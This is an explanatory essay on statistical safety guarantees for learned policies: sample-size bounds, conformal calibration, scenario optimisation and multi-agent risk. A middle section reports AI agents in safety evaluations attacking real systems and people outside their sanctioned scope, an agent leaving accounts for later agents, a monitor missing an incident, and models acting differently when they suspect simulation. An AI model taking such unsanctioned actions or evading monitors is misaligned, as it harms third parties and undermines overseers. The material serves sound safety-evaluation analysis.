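# Statistical safety guarantees for learned policies under distribution shift and multi-agent interaction

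## What a guarantee from samples claims

A statistical safety guarantee is an upper bound on the probability that a system will break a safety condition, calculated from a finite number of trials. Engineers use such bounds when they cannot prove safety from equations, which is usually the case for systems that follow a learned rule, such as a neural network trained on recorded driving. They run the system many times, count the failures, and work out what the count implies about future runs. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, call this step from observed to unobserved behaviour a central challenge for methods that work directly from data.

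The approach is appealing because it assumes little. Its bounds are *distribution-free*, meaning that they hold for any distribution of trials, provided the trials are generated as the argument assumes. That assumption is hard to meet under distribution shift, where the conditions of use differ from those of testing, and when learned systems interact with one another or with people.

A delivery robot carries parcels along a pavement among pedestrians. Its *policy* is the rule, learned from data, that maps what the robot observes (camera images, its own speed, the address) to what it does (steer, brake, wait). The *constraint* is the condition a trip must satisfy to count as safe, for example that the robot never comes within half a metre of a person. A *run* is one whole trip from depot to doorstep, including every pedestrian, cyclist and other robot involved. A run that breaks the constraint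 three times still counts as one violating run. The *violation probability*, p, is the chance that a new run breaks the constraint. The operator picks a *tolerance*, ε, which is the largest p it will accept. Because p is unknown, the operator looks for evidence that p ≤ ε.

Test runs are a random sample, and an unlucky sample can make a bad robot look good. The operator therefore also states a *confidence*, 1−δ, which is the chance, over random draws of the sample, that the announced bound is true. Learning theorists call such statements "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where δ measures the "probably" and ε the "approximately". Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. They sample the random disturbances acting on a system without knowing their distribution. If their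 procedure accepts the system, they can state with confidence at least 1−δ that it will stay inside a safe region for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1−ε.

Runs are *independent* when the outcome of one does not alter the probabilities for the rest. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines runs as *exchangeable* when reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent runs from a single distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable runs need not be independent. Suppose the operator picks one neighbourhood at random and makes all its test runs there. The runs are exchangeable because their order carries no information. They are not independent, because a near miss on the first run suggests a crowded neighbourhood and so makes a near miss on the second more likely.

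### Runs without a violation

Suppose the operator makes n independent runs and none breaks the constraint. If p were larger than ε, each run would have come out clean with probability below 1−ε, and all n of them with probability below (1−ε)^n. So the operator chooses n large enough that

(1−ε)^n ≤ δ

and announces p ≤ ε if every run is clean. A policy with p above ε then has at most a chance δ of slipping through. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−ε), which for small ε is close to ln(1/δ)/ε.

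For a tolerance of 1% and a confidence of 99.9% (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001), the formula requires at least 688 clean runs. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% only doubles the number, to 1,375. Tightening the tolerance has a larger effect, because the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/ε. For a tolerance of one violation in a million trips (ε = 0.000001) at 99.9% confidence, the operator needs about 6.9 million clean runs.

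A fleet of a thousand robots that each make a hundred trips a day completes 100,000 runs daily. At that scale, a 1% tolerance permits an average of a thousand violations a day, while a tolerance of one in a million permits one every ten days. A single robot making a hundred trips a day would need 189 years to complete 6.9 million test runs. The whole fleet would need 69 days, but running a thousand robots on the pavements for that long would already amount to deploying them.

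The 99.9% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular robot is safe. Suppose all of a workshop's policies have a p just above 1%. About one in a thousand will pass the 688-run test, and every one that passes will be unsafe. The probability that a policy is safe given that it passed depends on the distribution of p among the policies tested, which the bound does not use.

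The zero-failure test also often rejects good policies. A robot with p = 0.001, a tenth of the tolerance, completes 688 runs without a violation only about half the time.

### Runs with some violations

An operator who sees a violation does not have to throw the test away. The same reasoning works with a count k of violating runs out of n. For any candidate value of p, the chance of seeing k or fewer violations is

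Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. This chance falls as p rises. The upper bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to δ: any larger p would have made so low a count a rarer event than the operator is willing to put down to luck. With k = 0 the sum has one term, (1−p)^n, and the zero-failure bound comes back. With k = 1, a tolerance of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%, the requirement goes from 688 runs to 920. The operator should fix in advance how many runs it will make, since one who keeps adding runs until the count looks good has given the policy several chances to pass.

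To give the interval a lower end as well, the statistician splits δ evenly between the two sides. The upper end is the p at which k or fewer violations have probability δ/2, and the lower end is the p at which k or more have probability δ/2. This is the exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval. It is called "exact" because it uses the binomial formula, which many textbooks replace with a bell-curve approximation that is unreliable when violations are few.

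### Ten of 122 agent runs

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), contains a count to which the interval applies. AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published the report in August 2026 after a cybersecurity evaluation went wrong. In each run, an AI agent (a language model that acts over many steps with software tools) had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, but the interval is calculated from the number of runs, so k is 10 and n is 122. The observed rate is 8.2%, and the exact 95% interval is 4.0% to 14.6%.

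That interval describes runs with the same mix of models and conditions as the 122 sampled, which pooled seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions, switched off. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Ordinary use is a different population, and AISI reported no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

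The mix matters a good deal. All but one of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The other involved GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI. Applying the formula to each group gives:

| Models | Runs | Violating runs | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0–36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1–14.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
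| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0–14.6% |

If AISI had run the seven models equally often, and each had violated at the rate observed here, the pooled rate would have been about 3.4%. The 8.2% therefore depends partly on how many runs went to Mythos 5. Even the last group's row is weak evidence of safety, because 44 runs without a violation, spread over five models, are consistent with a rate of several per cent in any one of them.

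The runs were also not independent. One agent left behind instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. Because the violations are clustered, the 122 runs carry less information than 122 independent runs would, and the true uncertainty is wider than 4.0% to 14.6%. We can't tell how much wider from the published counts.

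Even for a single model, the rate depends on where a run begins. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports an October 2026 experiment in which Anthropic restarted agents from one point partway through the transcript of the most serious run. Mythos 5 launched the unsanctioned attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This is consistent with the 21% in the table, which covers runs that start at the beginning of the task, because the replays start shortly before a decision that the model had already made badly once.

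The number of violations also depends on how a violation is defined. OpenAI, in its account of third-party tests of its models, wrote that AISI had intended to let agents attack only the specified simulated networks. Nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. That does not excuse the behaviour, but a test that stated the rule in the prompt would have sampled yet another population, perhaps one with a lower violation rate.

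### Unseen, rare, impossible

People who report on safety tests easily conflate three claims that need different evidence: that they saw no violation, that violations are rare, and that violations cannot happen.

A report that no violations were seen is only as reliable as the search of the records behind it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The wider search makes a fifth less likely but does not rule it out, particularly since one class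 of the company's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's environment as simulated.

Imperfect detection loosens the bound. If a review catches each violating run with probability d, it records a violation in a given run with probability p·d. Clean records bound that product by ε, so the bound on p is ε/d, which requires an estimate of d. If the review catches half of all violations, 688 clean records bound the violation probability at 2%, compared with 1% for a perfect review.

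The binomial argument shows, with confidence 1−δ, that the probability p of a violation is at most ε for the population sampled. This guarantee covers only the constraint that the operator wrote down, so a robot certified to keep half a metre from pedestrians may still run red lights.

No finite number of test runs can by itself show that violations are impossible. A policy that fails on average once in ten million runs passes a test of 6.9 million runs about half the time. Ruling out violations requires knowing how the system behaves between the samples. Samari and colleagues divide guarantees from data into those that are statistical, those that rely on Lipschitz continuity, and those that exploit the structure of the system. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast an outcome can change as the conditions change. Suppose that in one run the robot's closest approach to a pedestrian was 0.9 metres,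 and that this distance changes by at most 2 metres for each metre the pedestrian's starting point moves. Then the robot also keeps the half-metre gap for every starting point within 0.2 metres of the tested one, and enough such runs could cover the whole pavement.

Worst-case guarantees require somebody to know the constant, and there may not be a useful one for a pedestrian who steps out or waits depending on a glance. These guarantees also reduce performance. Wu and colleagues turned to a probabilistic guarantee because demanding safety under every possible disturbance can be overly conservative or mean that no certificate exists.

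### Marginal and calibration-conditional guarantees

The tests above used runs to check a fixed half-metre constraint. Operators also use runs to set a safety margin. Suppose the robot predicts where each pedestrian will walk and keeps a margin around the prediction. The operator sets aside n runs as *calibration data* and does not use them to train the policy or the predictor. For each of these runs, the operator records a *nonconformity score* (*score* for short), here the largest distance between a predicted and an actual position. Conformal prediction, which Lindemann and colleagues survey, sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets the margin equal to the score in position (n+1)(1−ε), rounded up to a whole number.

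With n = 99 and ε = 0.01, the margin is the 99th score, which is the largest. If a new run is exchangeable with these 99, its score is, by symmetry, equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties), so it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest and exceeding the margin. With fewer than 99 runs, the method returns an infinite margin, which is unusable.

That 1% is a *marginal guarantee*, which averages over both the calibration data and the new run. But an operator calibrates once and then keeps using the resulting margin. A *calibration-conditional guarantee* applies to that particular margin. With confidence 1−δ over the draw of the calibration data, a new run exceeds it with probability at most ε.

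An operator who sets the margin at the largest of 99 independent scores can get a failure rate well above the 1% average. The largest score falls short of the distance that exactly 1% of runs exceed only if all 99 scores do, which happens with probability 0.99^99, or about 37%. So more than a third of operators who follow the procedure correctly get a margin that fails more than 1% of the time, and about one in twenty get a margin that fails more than 3% of the time. The average is still 1% because the other operators' margins fail less often. Lindemann and colleagues give the general result that, when scores vary continuously, the share of new runs that a margin covers is random and follows a beta distribution, which narrows as the calibration set grows.

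If the operator again takes the largest score as the margin, the 1% bound holds with confidence 99.9% when 0.99^n ≤ 0.001. This is the zero-failure condition, so the operator again needs 688 runs. The survey also lists simple, ready-made corrections that take a higher-ranked score than the basic recipe does, but they need many runs at small tolerances. For the same ε and δ, the version based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, needs roughly 35,000 runs before it returns a finite margin. A refinement meant for small tolerances needs roughly 3,800.

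An experiment in the survey illustrates a working marginal guarantee. A simulated robot had to visit two places that it located with noisy sensors, using a margin intended to cover the sensor error with 95% probability. Over 500 repeats of the whole procedure, each with fresh calibration data, coverage was 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration runs respectively, about as close to 95% as 500 repeats allow. An operator in the field does not get 500 fresh calibrations, so the calibration-conditional guarantee is the appropriate one for certifying a robot with one fixed margin.

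### The five premises

The argument from clean test runs to safe deployment has five premises.

1. The developer fixed the policy before drawing the test runs.
2. Each run contains the whole system that will operate in deployment, all agents included.
3. The runs are independent or exchangeable.
4. Deployment draws its runs from the same distribution as the test.
5. Nobody picks inputs after studying the policy.

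The conclusion is that, with confidence 1−δ, the violation probability in deployment is at most ε.

If the policy is fixed (premise 1), whether a run violates the constraint depends on that run alone, and the test has a single violation probability p to bound. Choosing a policy based on its test results breaks this premise. Suppose a developer trains a thousand policies, each with a p of exactly 1%, tests each on its own 688 runs, and deploys one that had no violations. Each policy had about one chance in a thousand of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Wu and colleagues raise a related doubt about earlier work on safety certificates, because a bound that holds for each candidate separately may not hold for the one chosen using the data. Scenario optimisation and conformal calibration are two ways to account for this choice.

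Independence (premise 3) lets the operator multiply the n probabilities into (1−p)^n. Exchangeability alone does not, but it gives a weaker, marginal result. Across the n test runs and the first deployment run, "only the last run violates" is by symmetry exactly as probable as "only the first run violates", or only the second, and so on. At most one of these n+1 events can happen, so each has probability at most 1/(n+1). For 688 test runs, the chance that all of them are clean and the next run violates is at most one in 689. This bound applies to one further run, averaged over every way the test could have gone. In the neighbourhood example, it guarantees nothing about the particular neighbourhood where the robot will work for the next year. Dependence between agents that share a run is a further difficulty.

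The argument so far has bounded p for the test. Premises 2, 4 and 5 imply that p is the same in deployment.

If each test run contained one robot but the operator deploys twenty, premise 2 fails and the test bounded the wrong quantity. Even if the robots ignored each other and each had a p of 1%, at least one violation would occur in 18% of twenty-robot runs. Robots that react to each other may do better or far worse, and single-robot tests can't show which.

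Testers of AI agents find premise 4, that the test and deployment distributions are the same, the hardest to defend. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) covers a later AISI test, run entirely in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI said the main limitation was that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation. If it does, the attack rate in deployment can differ from the rate in simulation, and more simulated runs would only improve the estimate of the simulated rate.

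The direction of the error is also unclear. In simulated replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which suggests that a simulation could overstate the danger. Mythos 5 continued when Anthropic edited the transcript to make the environment look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic says that building evaluations that represent how a system behaves in deployment is an open research problem. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI's October 2026 follow-up covered only cybersecurity evaluations and left open whether the same faults appear elsewhere.

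Premise 5 is separate from premise 4, although an adversary also changes the distribution, because the adversary aims the change at the policy. A robot with a p of one in a million fails in some rare arrangement of people and obstacles that ordinary traffic produces once in a million trips. Someone who has watched the robot long enough to work out that arrangement can set it up every afternoon. The 6.9 million clean runs would still be a correct test of the robot in ordinary traffic, but its failure rate there would no longer be the one that matters.

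## Policies chosen with the same data

Premise 1 of the certification argument requires the developer to fix the policy before drawing the test runs. Developers who learn policies from data tend instead to look at the runs and adjust the policy until none of them fail. Garatti and Campi (2026) point out in *Learning by Compression* that estimating the risk is then far harder than for a fixed event, because the failure event depends on the data.

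In an extreme example, points fall at random on the circumference of a circle, and an algorithm returns the smallest convex shape containing all of them, a polygon with its corners on the circle. A new point counts as a violation if it lands outside the polygon. Every sampled point lies inside, so the observed violation rate is zero. But the polygon touches the circle only at the sampled points, so a new point lands outside with probability one, however large the sample. Similarly, a delivery robot that had memorised the exact positions of the pedestrians in its test runs, and braked for nobody else, would have an observed violation rate of zero in those runs.

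### Counting the candidates

The simplest repair is to count the policies the developer could have chosen. Suppose the developer lists m candidates before sampling and tries all of them on the same n runs. A candidate whose violation probability exceeds ε comes out clean with probability below (1−ε)^n. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the *union bound*), so some bad candidate comes out clean with probability at most m(1−ε)^n. Keeping this below δ requires

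n ≥ ln(m/δ) / ln(1/(1−ε)).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, going from one candidate to 100 raises the requirement from 688 clean runs to 1,146. A million candidates need 2,062. The developer may then deploy any clean candidate, for any reason. The candidates can share runs or resemble one another because the union bound doesn't require independence.

The number m must count every policy the developer could have ended up with, which may be many more than the developer tried. Suppose the developer retrains up to ten times with fixed random seeds, learns only whether each policy passed, and stops at the first success. Then there are ten candidates, because each failure leads to only one possible next policy. If the developer instead looks at which test run failed and retrains on it, each failed policy can lead to as many different next policies as there are test runs.

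In principle, the union bound even covers neural networks, because a computer stores each weight with finitely many digits. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so the formula requires about 2.2 billion clean runs, which is too many test trips to drive in practice. The bound is this loose because it treats the settings as unrelated, although most of them behave almost exactly like their neighbours.

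### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation uses the geometry of the design problem instead of the number of candidates. The developer chooses d numbers, the *decision variables*, to minimise an objective function. Each of N independent samples, called *scenarios*, adds one constraint that these numbers must satisfy.

Suppose wind, kerbs and heavy parcels push the delivery robot sideways, and the developer wants to know how wide a strip of pavement must be clear before the robot enters it. The decision variables are the strip's left and right edges, so d = 2, and the objective is to minimize the strip's width. In each scenario the robot drifts some distance to either side, and the solution is the narrowest strip that contains the drift in all N scenarios.

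This solution depends only on the two scenarios with the furthest drift to the left and to the right. Removing either one makes the strip narrower. A scenario whose removal changes the solution is called a *support constraint*. A convex problem with d decision variables has at most d of them, much as a corner of a flat shape is where two edges meet.

This limit bounds the probability that a new scenario violates the solution. Suppose we add one new scenario to the N old ones and solve the problem with all N+1. If the new scenario is not a support constraint of this larger problem, removing it leaves the solution unchanged, so the strip computed from the N old scenarios already contained it. The new scenario can therefore violate the old solution only if it is a support constraint of the larger problem. At most d of the N+1 scenarios are support constraints, and by symmetry each scenario is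 equally likely to be one, so the new scenario violates the old solution with probability at most d/(N+1).

That is a marginal guarantee, averaged over the draw of the scenarios. For the solution the developer actually has, Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that the violation probability exceeds ε with probability at most

Σ (from i = 0 to d−1) C(N, i) · ε^i · (1−ε)^(N−i).

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, restate the theorem and note that it is exact for *fully supported* problems, which always have exactly d support constraints. The same sum gives the bound for a fixed policy with d−1 violations in N runs, so tuning d numbers on the data requires as many runs as certifying a fixed policy that had d−1 violations in testing. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, one decision variable requires 688 runs, the same as a fixed policy with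 no violations, and the two edges of the strip require 920.

Engineers often use a simpler sufficient condition:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.000001, the condition requires 953 scenarios with ten decision variables. It is somewhat loose, since the exact sum requires only 643. With a million decision variables, the condition requires about 40 million scenarios, and the exact sum still requires about 20 million because d/N alone must be below ε.

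The required sample size is prohibitive even for a network with a million weights, which is small by current standards. The theorem also doesn't apply, because the problem isn't convex. Convexity means that if two settings of the decision variables both satisfy a scenario's constraint, so does every mixture of the two. Strips meet this condition, but network weights generally don't. For example, one network may pass a pedestrian safely on the left and another safely on the right, while a network with weights halfway between may steer straight ahead.

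Without convexity, the number of support constraints can grow without limit even when there is only one decision variable. Suppose each scenario has one numbered loading bay blocked, and the robot uses the lowest-numbered bay that is not blocked in any scenario. If bays 0 to 9 are blocked in ten scenarios, one in each, the robot uses bay 10, and deleting any of the ten scenarios changes the robot's choice.

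Scenario optimisation also needs more information from each sample than a test does. The developer has to know whether every possible setting of the decision variables would have satisfied the constraint in scenario i. This is easy with sideways drift, because the drift does not depend on where the developer draws the edges. But when pedestrians react to the robot, a recording shows only how they behaved around the policy running at the time.

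### Certifying a network anyway

The most direct alternative is a held-out test. The developer splits the data, trains on one part, and applies the binomial bound to the other. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.000001, 270 held-out runs without a failure are enough to certify a network of any size. However, runs used for testing can't improve the policy. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this conflict with a classifier of handwritten digits, which errs more often when trained on less data, while a smaller test set gives a looser bound. A held-out set also works for only one policy. A developer who fails the test, retrains and reuses the same runs must again account for the number of candidate policies.

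Developers can also fix the network using other data, then put a small tunable safety layer around it. For the scenario theorem, only the layer's few parameters then count. The layer has to be convex in those parameters, but the system beneath it can be arbitrarily complicated. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, show how to achieve this for a system they can observe but not model. They look for a *barrier function*, which assigns each state a number that is negative if the state is unsafe. If the number is at least zero now and cannot fall below a fixed fraction of itself in one step, the system stays in the region where the function is non-negative. They build the function as a weighted sum of fixed terms, so each observed transition gives a linear inequality in the weights, even if the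 system is nonlinear.

With 50 weights, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, their condition requires about 13,000 observed steps, regardless of the state's dimension. The resulting guarantee covers only one step from a state drawn uniformly from the safe states, and a robot in traffic does not visit states uniformly. The 1% allowed by ε is also a share of all the safe states, so if the certified region contains only half of them, the system may leave the region from up to 2% of the states inside it.

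The remaining route keeps all the data for training and afterwards counts the samples that determined the result. If ten runs out of 1,000 suffice to reproduce the policy exactly, then the other 990 have in effect tested it. The developer didn't choose those ten in advance, so the bound has to pay for the choice. Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros (2014), in *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization*, use a theorem that amounts to a union bound over subsets. There are C(N, d) ways to pick d samples out of N, and for each way the remaining samples all come out clean under a bad policy with probability below (1−ε)^(N−d). The chance of being fooled is therefore at most

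C(N, d) · (1−ε)^(N−d).

For 1,000 runs, ten determining ones and δ = 0.000001, this gives a violation probability of at most 6.6%.

In *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, Campi and Garatti (2023) obtained tighter bounds for algorithms with a property they call *preference*. An algorithm has this property if, once a set of samples has failed to be the determining set, adding more samples to the data cannot make it the determining set. Many training methods lack this property, including the usual ones for neural networks. Paccagnan and colleagues add it by wrapping the training method in a loop called Pick-to-Learn. The loop starts with an initial policy and an empty training set. It finds the run on which the current policy has its worst violation, adds it to the training set, retrains, and repeats until the policy has no violations on the runs it has not trained on. The bound depends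 only on how many runs the loop picked.

If the loop stops after picking ten of 1,000 runs, the formula bounds the violation probability at 3.8%, at the same confidence. A held-out test on half the runs would give 2.7% if none of the 500 had a violation, so the loop doesn't always give the tighter bound. Its advantages are that the training method could draw on all 1,000 runs and that, if the loop stops early, the policy gets a certificate without further testing. A loop that picks 400 runs also produces a certificate, but it permits a violation probability above 40%.

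The developer can also run the loop for every possible number of picks and deploy whichever policy looks best. By the union bound, confidence falls from 1−δ to 1−Nδ for N runs, which is still 99.9% when N = 1,000 and δ = 0.000001. The bound depends on δ only logarithmically, so using a δ this small loosens it only slightly.

*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) reports tight compression bounds for deep networks trained with Pick-to-Learn on images and text, including the compact language model DistilBERT. These are classification tasks with independent examples, which are much easier to collect than trips along a pavement.

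Two older approaches, VC-dimension bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds, also need no held-out data. The *VC dimension* of a class of policies is the size of the largest set of runs that its policies can divide into safe and unsafe in every possible way. Bounds based on it hold for every policy in the class at once, but Paccagnan and colleagues describe them as often loose or even vacuous, meaning that they permit a violation probability of 100%. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy, and they loosen as that distribution differs more from one chosen before seeing the data. In the classical version, with 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, the margin above the observed violation rate is 7.4 percentage points even when the two distributions are identical.

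Garatti and Campi (2026) prove a compression bound in which the violation probability is at most k/N plus a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where k is the number of determining samples plus any others on which the policy fails. The margin shrinks at the same rate as for a fixed event, whereas earlier bounds had an extra logarithmic factor. Learning from the data therefore does not slow down the estimate of risk, a conclusion Garatti and Campi call surprising. The result does not yet help developers with ordinary amounts of data. For ten determining samples out of 1,000 and δ = 0.000001, the construction in the new proof gives a bound of 37%, compared with 3.8% from the older formula, and Garatti and Campi say that their choice is useful only as N becomes large. In the circle example, every point is a corner of the polygon, so k = N and the bound correctly allows a violation probability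 of 100%.

### When more samples do not help

The circle example also shows that some design methods never become safe, however much data they get. A method is *PAC learnable* if, for every tolerance and confidence level, there is a single sample size that suffices for every distribution. *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) examines which methods have this property, among those whose result satisfies all the sampled constraints. It adds a necessary condition to the sufficient ones already known, but does not give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

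Earlier work had shown that a method is learnable if the policies it can return have a finite VC dimension, or if some fixed number of samples always determines its result. Berger and Jungers show that neither condition is necessary. They construct a convex problem with two decision variables that is learnable by the scenario theorem although its VC dimension is infinite. They also give a learnable method that adds up the numbers in all its samples, so no fixed number of samples determines the result, but its VC dimension is 1. In the standard theory of classification, the analogous conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

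Berger and Jungers' necessary condition for learnability uses a new quantity, the *dVC dimension*. It is the size of the largest set of possible constraints for which the method's result, given samples from the set, always satisfies the sampled constraints and violates all the others. If the dVC dimension is infinite, then for any sample size N there is such a set with at least 2N constraints. If every constraint in the set is equally likely, the N samples cover at most half of them, so the result violates a newly drawn constraint with probability at least one half. A learnable method must therefore have a finite dVC dimension. This condition isn't sufficient, because Berger and Jungers also give a method with a dVC dimension of at most 2 whose risk stays at one half, with probability at least one half, for every sample size.

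They apply the conditions to a robot that has to get from one point to another past a barrier whose angle is random. If the planner computes the shortest path of any shape around the sampled barriers, its dVC dimension is infinite, and no number of samples guarantees a low violation probability. If it computes the shortest parabola, the result depends only on the one barrier that the parabola touches. The union bound over subsets then requires 1,410 sampled barriers for a 1% tolerance at 99.9% confidence. The parabola is longer than the unrestricted path, but it is the only one of the two that the developer can certify from the training samples. A held-out test could still measure the unrestricted path's risk, but that risk might be high, and more training data would not necessarily reduce it.

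### Calibrating a single margin

Conformal calibration restricts the choice even more than a parabola does, because the data determine only one number, the margin. The margin is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N+1)(1−ε) rounded up.

The calibration runs have to be separate from the training runs because a predictor makes smaller errors on the runs it was trained on than on new ones, so a margin based on those errors would be too small. With separate data, the calibration scores and the new run's score are independent draws from one distribution. Lindemann and colleagues also describe *full* conformal prediction, which needs no split. It retrains the predictor once for every possible outcome of the new run, treating old and new data alike. Their survey uses only the split version because all that retraining takes so much computation.

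A margin provides a safety guarantee when the planner tightens its constraint by that amount. In the survey's simulation with noisy sensors, the robot must come within 0.6 units of each place it visits. With a calibrated margin C, the planner aims to pass within 0.6 − C of the sensed location, so the robot comes within 0.6 of the true location whenever the sensor error is at most C. A larger C makes planning harder, and no plan exists if C exceeds 0.6.

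The choice of position in the sorted list therefore matters. Take N = 1,000 calibration runs and a tolerance of ε = 0.1. The plain rule picks the 901st smallest score. Its failure rate is 10% on average, but above 10% for about 48% of calibration sets. To bring that figure down to δ = 0.05, Lindemann and colleagues raise the level from 1−ε to

1 − ε + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)),

which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Here the level rises from 90% to 93.87%, and the threshold is the 939th smallest of the 1,000 scores. (It is the 940th in the survey's own convention, which first adds an infinite score to the list.)

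This is more conservative than the operator requested. Paccagnan and colleagues give the exact correction, which replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the binomial sum and requires only the 916th score.

| Rule | Score used as margin | Average failure rate | Chance that the failure rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 901st | 10.0% | 48% |
| Exact binomial correction | 916th | 8.5% | just under 5% |
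| Hoeffding correction | 939th | 6.2% | below 0.001% |

An operator who can evaluate a binomial sum has little reason to use the Hoeffding version, whose advantage is a shorter formula. The 916th and 939th scores may be close together, or far enough apart that a robot using the 916th gets through a crowd while one using the 939th waits for the crowd to leave.

These corrections don't cover an operator who also uses the calibration runs to choose a scoring method. An operator who tries 20 methods and keeps the one with the most convenient margin has to replace δ with δ/20, which moves the Hoeffding threshold from the 939th score to the 955th.

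### The margin as a scenario program

The binomial sum in the exact correction is the same as the one in the scenario theorem because, as O'Sullivan and colleagues explain, finding a margin is itself a scenario problem. The margin is the only decision variable, the objective is to minimize it, and each calibration run adds the constraint that the margin be at least that run's score. The solution is the largest score, and the run with that score provides the only support constraint.

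To get a lower position in the list, the operator discards the r largest scores, one after another, before solving. The discarded runs are exactly those that violate the margin, but the scenario theorem permits this with a looser bound. If the operator removes the support constraints in rounds and fixes the number of rounds beforehand, r + d replaces d in the bound. With one variable and r = 99 scores discarded out of N = 1,000, the average violation probability is (r+1)/(N+1) = 100/1,001, or 10.0%, the same as for the plain quantile. For continuous scores the result is exact and gives the same beta distribution that conformal prediction researchers had derived independently.

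O'Sullivan and colleagues also work in the opposite direction, deriving a scenario optimisation guarantee from conformal prediction. For a fully supported scenario problem, they define a run's score as the amount by which the solution violates that run's constraint. The rank argument of conformal prediction then bounds the average violation probability by d/(N+1). They have so far proved this direction only for fully supported problems without discarded samples.

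The number of discarded scores has to be fixed in advance, for the same reason as the policy in premise 1. O'Sullivan and colleagues criticise Lin and Bansal's 2024 attempt to connect the two methods because it chose this number after seeing all the samples. If the operator fixes the number beforehand and the developer trained the network on other runs, setting a margin around a network with a million weights requires as much data as setting one decision variable.

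## What counts as one sample when agents interact

Premise 2 of the certification argument requires each run to contain every agent that will operate in deployment, and premise 3 requires the runs to be independent or exchangeable. With several agents, an operator can easily violate both without noticing. An operator who tests twenty robots on one pavement for one afternoon could count twenty samples (one per robot), several hundred (one per trip) or just one (the whole run), and the bound depends heavily on which count the operator uses.

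### Individual and joint risk

Suppose each of twenty robots has an *individual* violation probability of 0.01, meaning that it breaks the constraint in 1% of runs. The *joint* violation probability is the chance that at least one robot breaks the constraint in a given run, and it depends on how their failures overlap. If the robots only ever fail together, for example because low sun blinds all their cameras at once, the joint probability is 0.01. If they fail independently, it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 0.18, as in the earlier twenty-robot example. If no two robots ever fail in the same run, it is 0.20. It cannot be higher, because the union bound applies to agents as it does to candidate policies.

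An operator who wants at most a 1% probability that any of the twenty robots fails, and doesn't know how their failures overlap, could therefore certify each robot to 0.05%. With δ = 0.001 also split twenty ways, this takes about 19,800 clean runs. Scoring the group as a whole, so that a run is clean only if all twenty robots were clean, takes only 688. The binomial argument applies to that single outcome however the robots' failures overlap.

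The operator can't count each robot's trip as a separate sample. Thirty-five runs with twenty robots each contain 700 trips, which would be enough for a 1% tolerance at 99.9% confidence if the trips were independent. But if the robots only fail together, and do so in slightly more than 1% of runs, all 35 runs will be free of failures about 70% of the time. At the confidence the operator promised, a failure rate above the tolerance should go undetected at most 0.1% of the time.

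Overlap between failures matters even more when one agent serves as a backup for another. Suppose a second robot watches the first and stops it before an accident, so that harm occurs only if both fail. If each robot fails with probability 1%, the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent and 1 in 100 if the robots always fail together. Without evidence about how often they fail together, the operator can guarantee only that the probability of harm is at most 1 in 100, the same as with the first robot alone.

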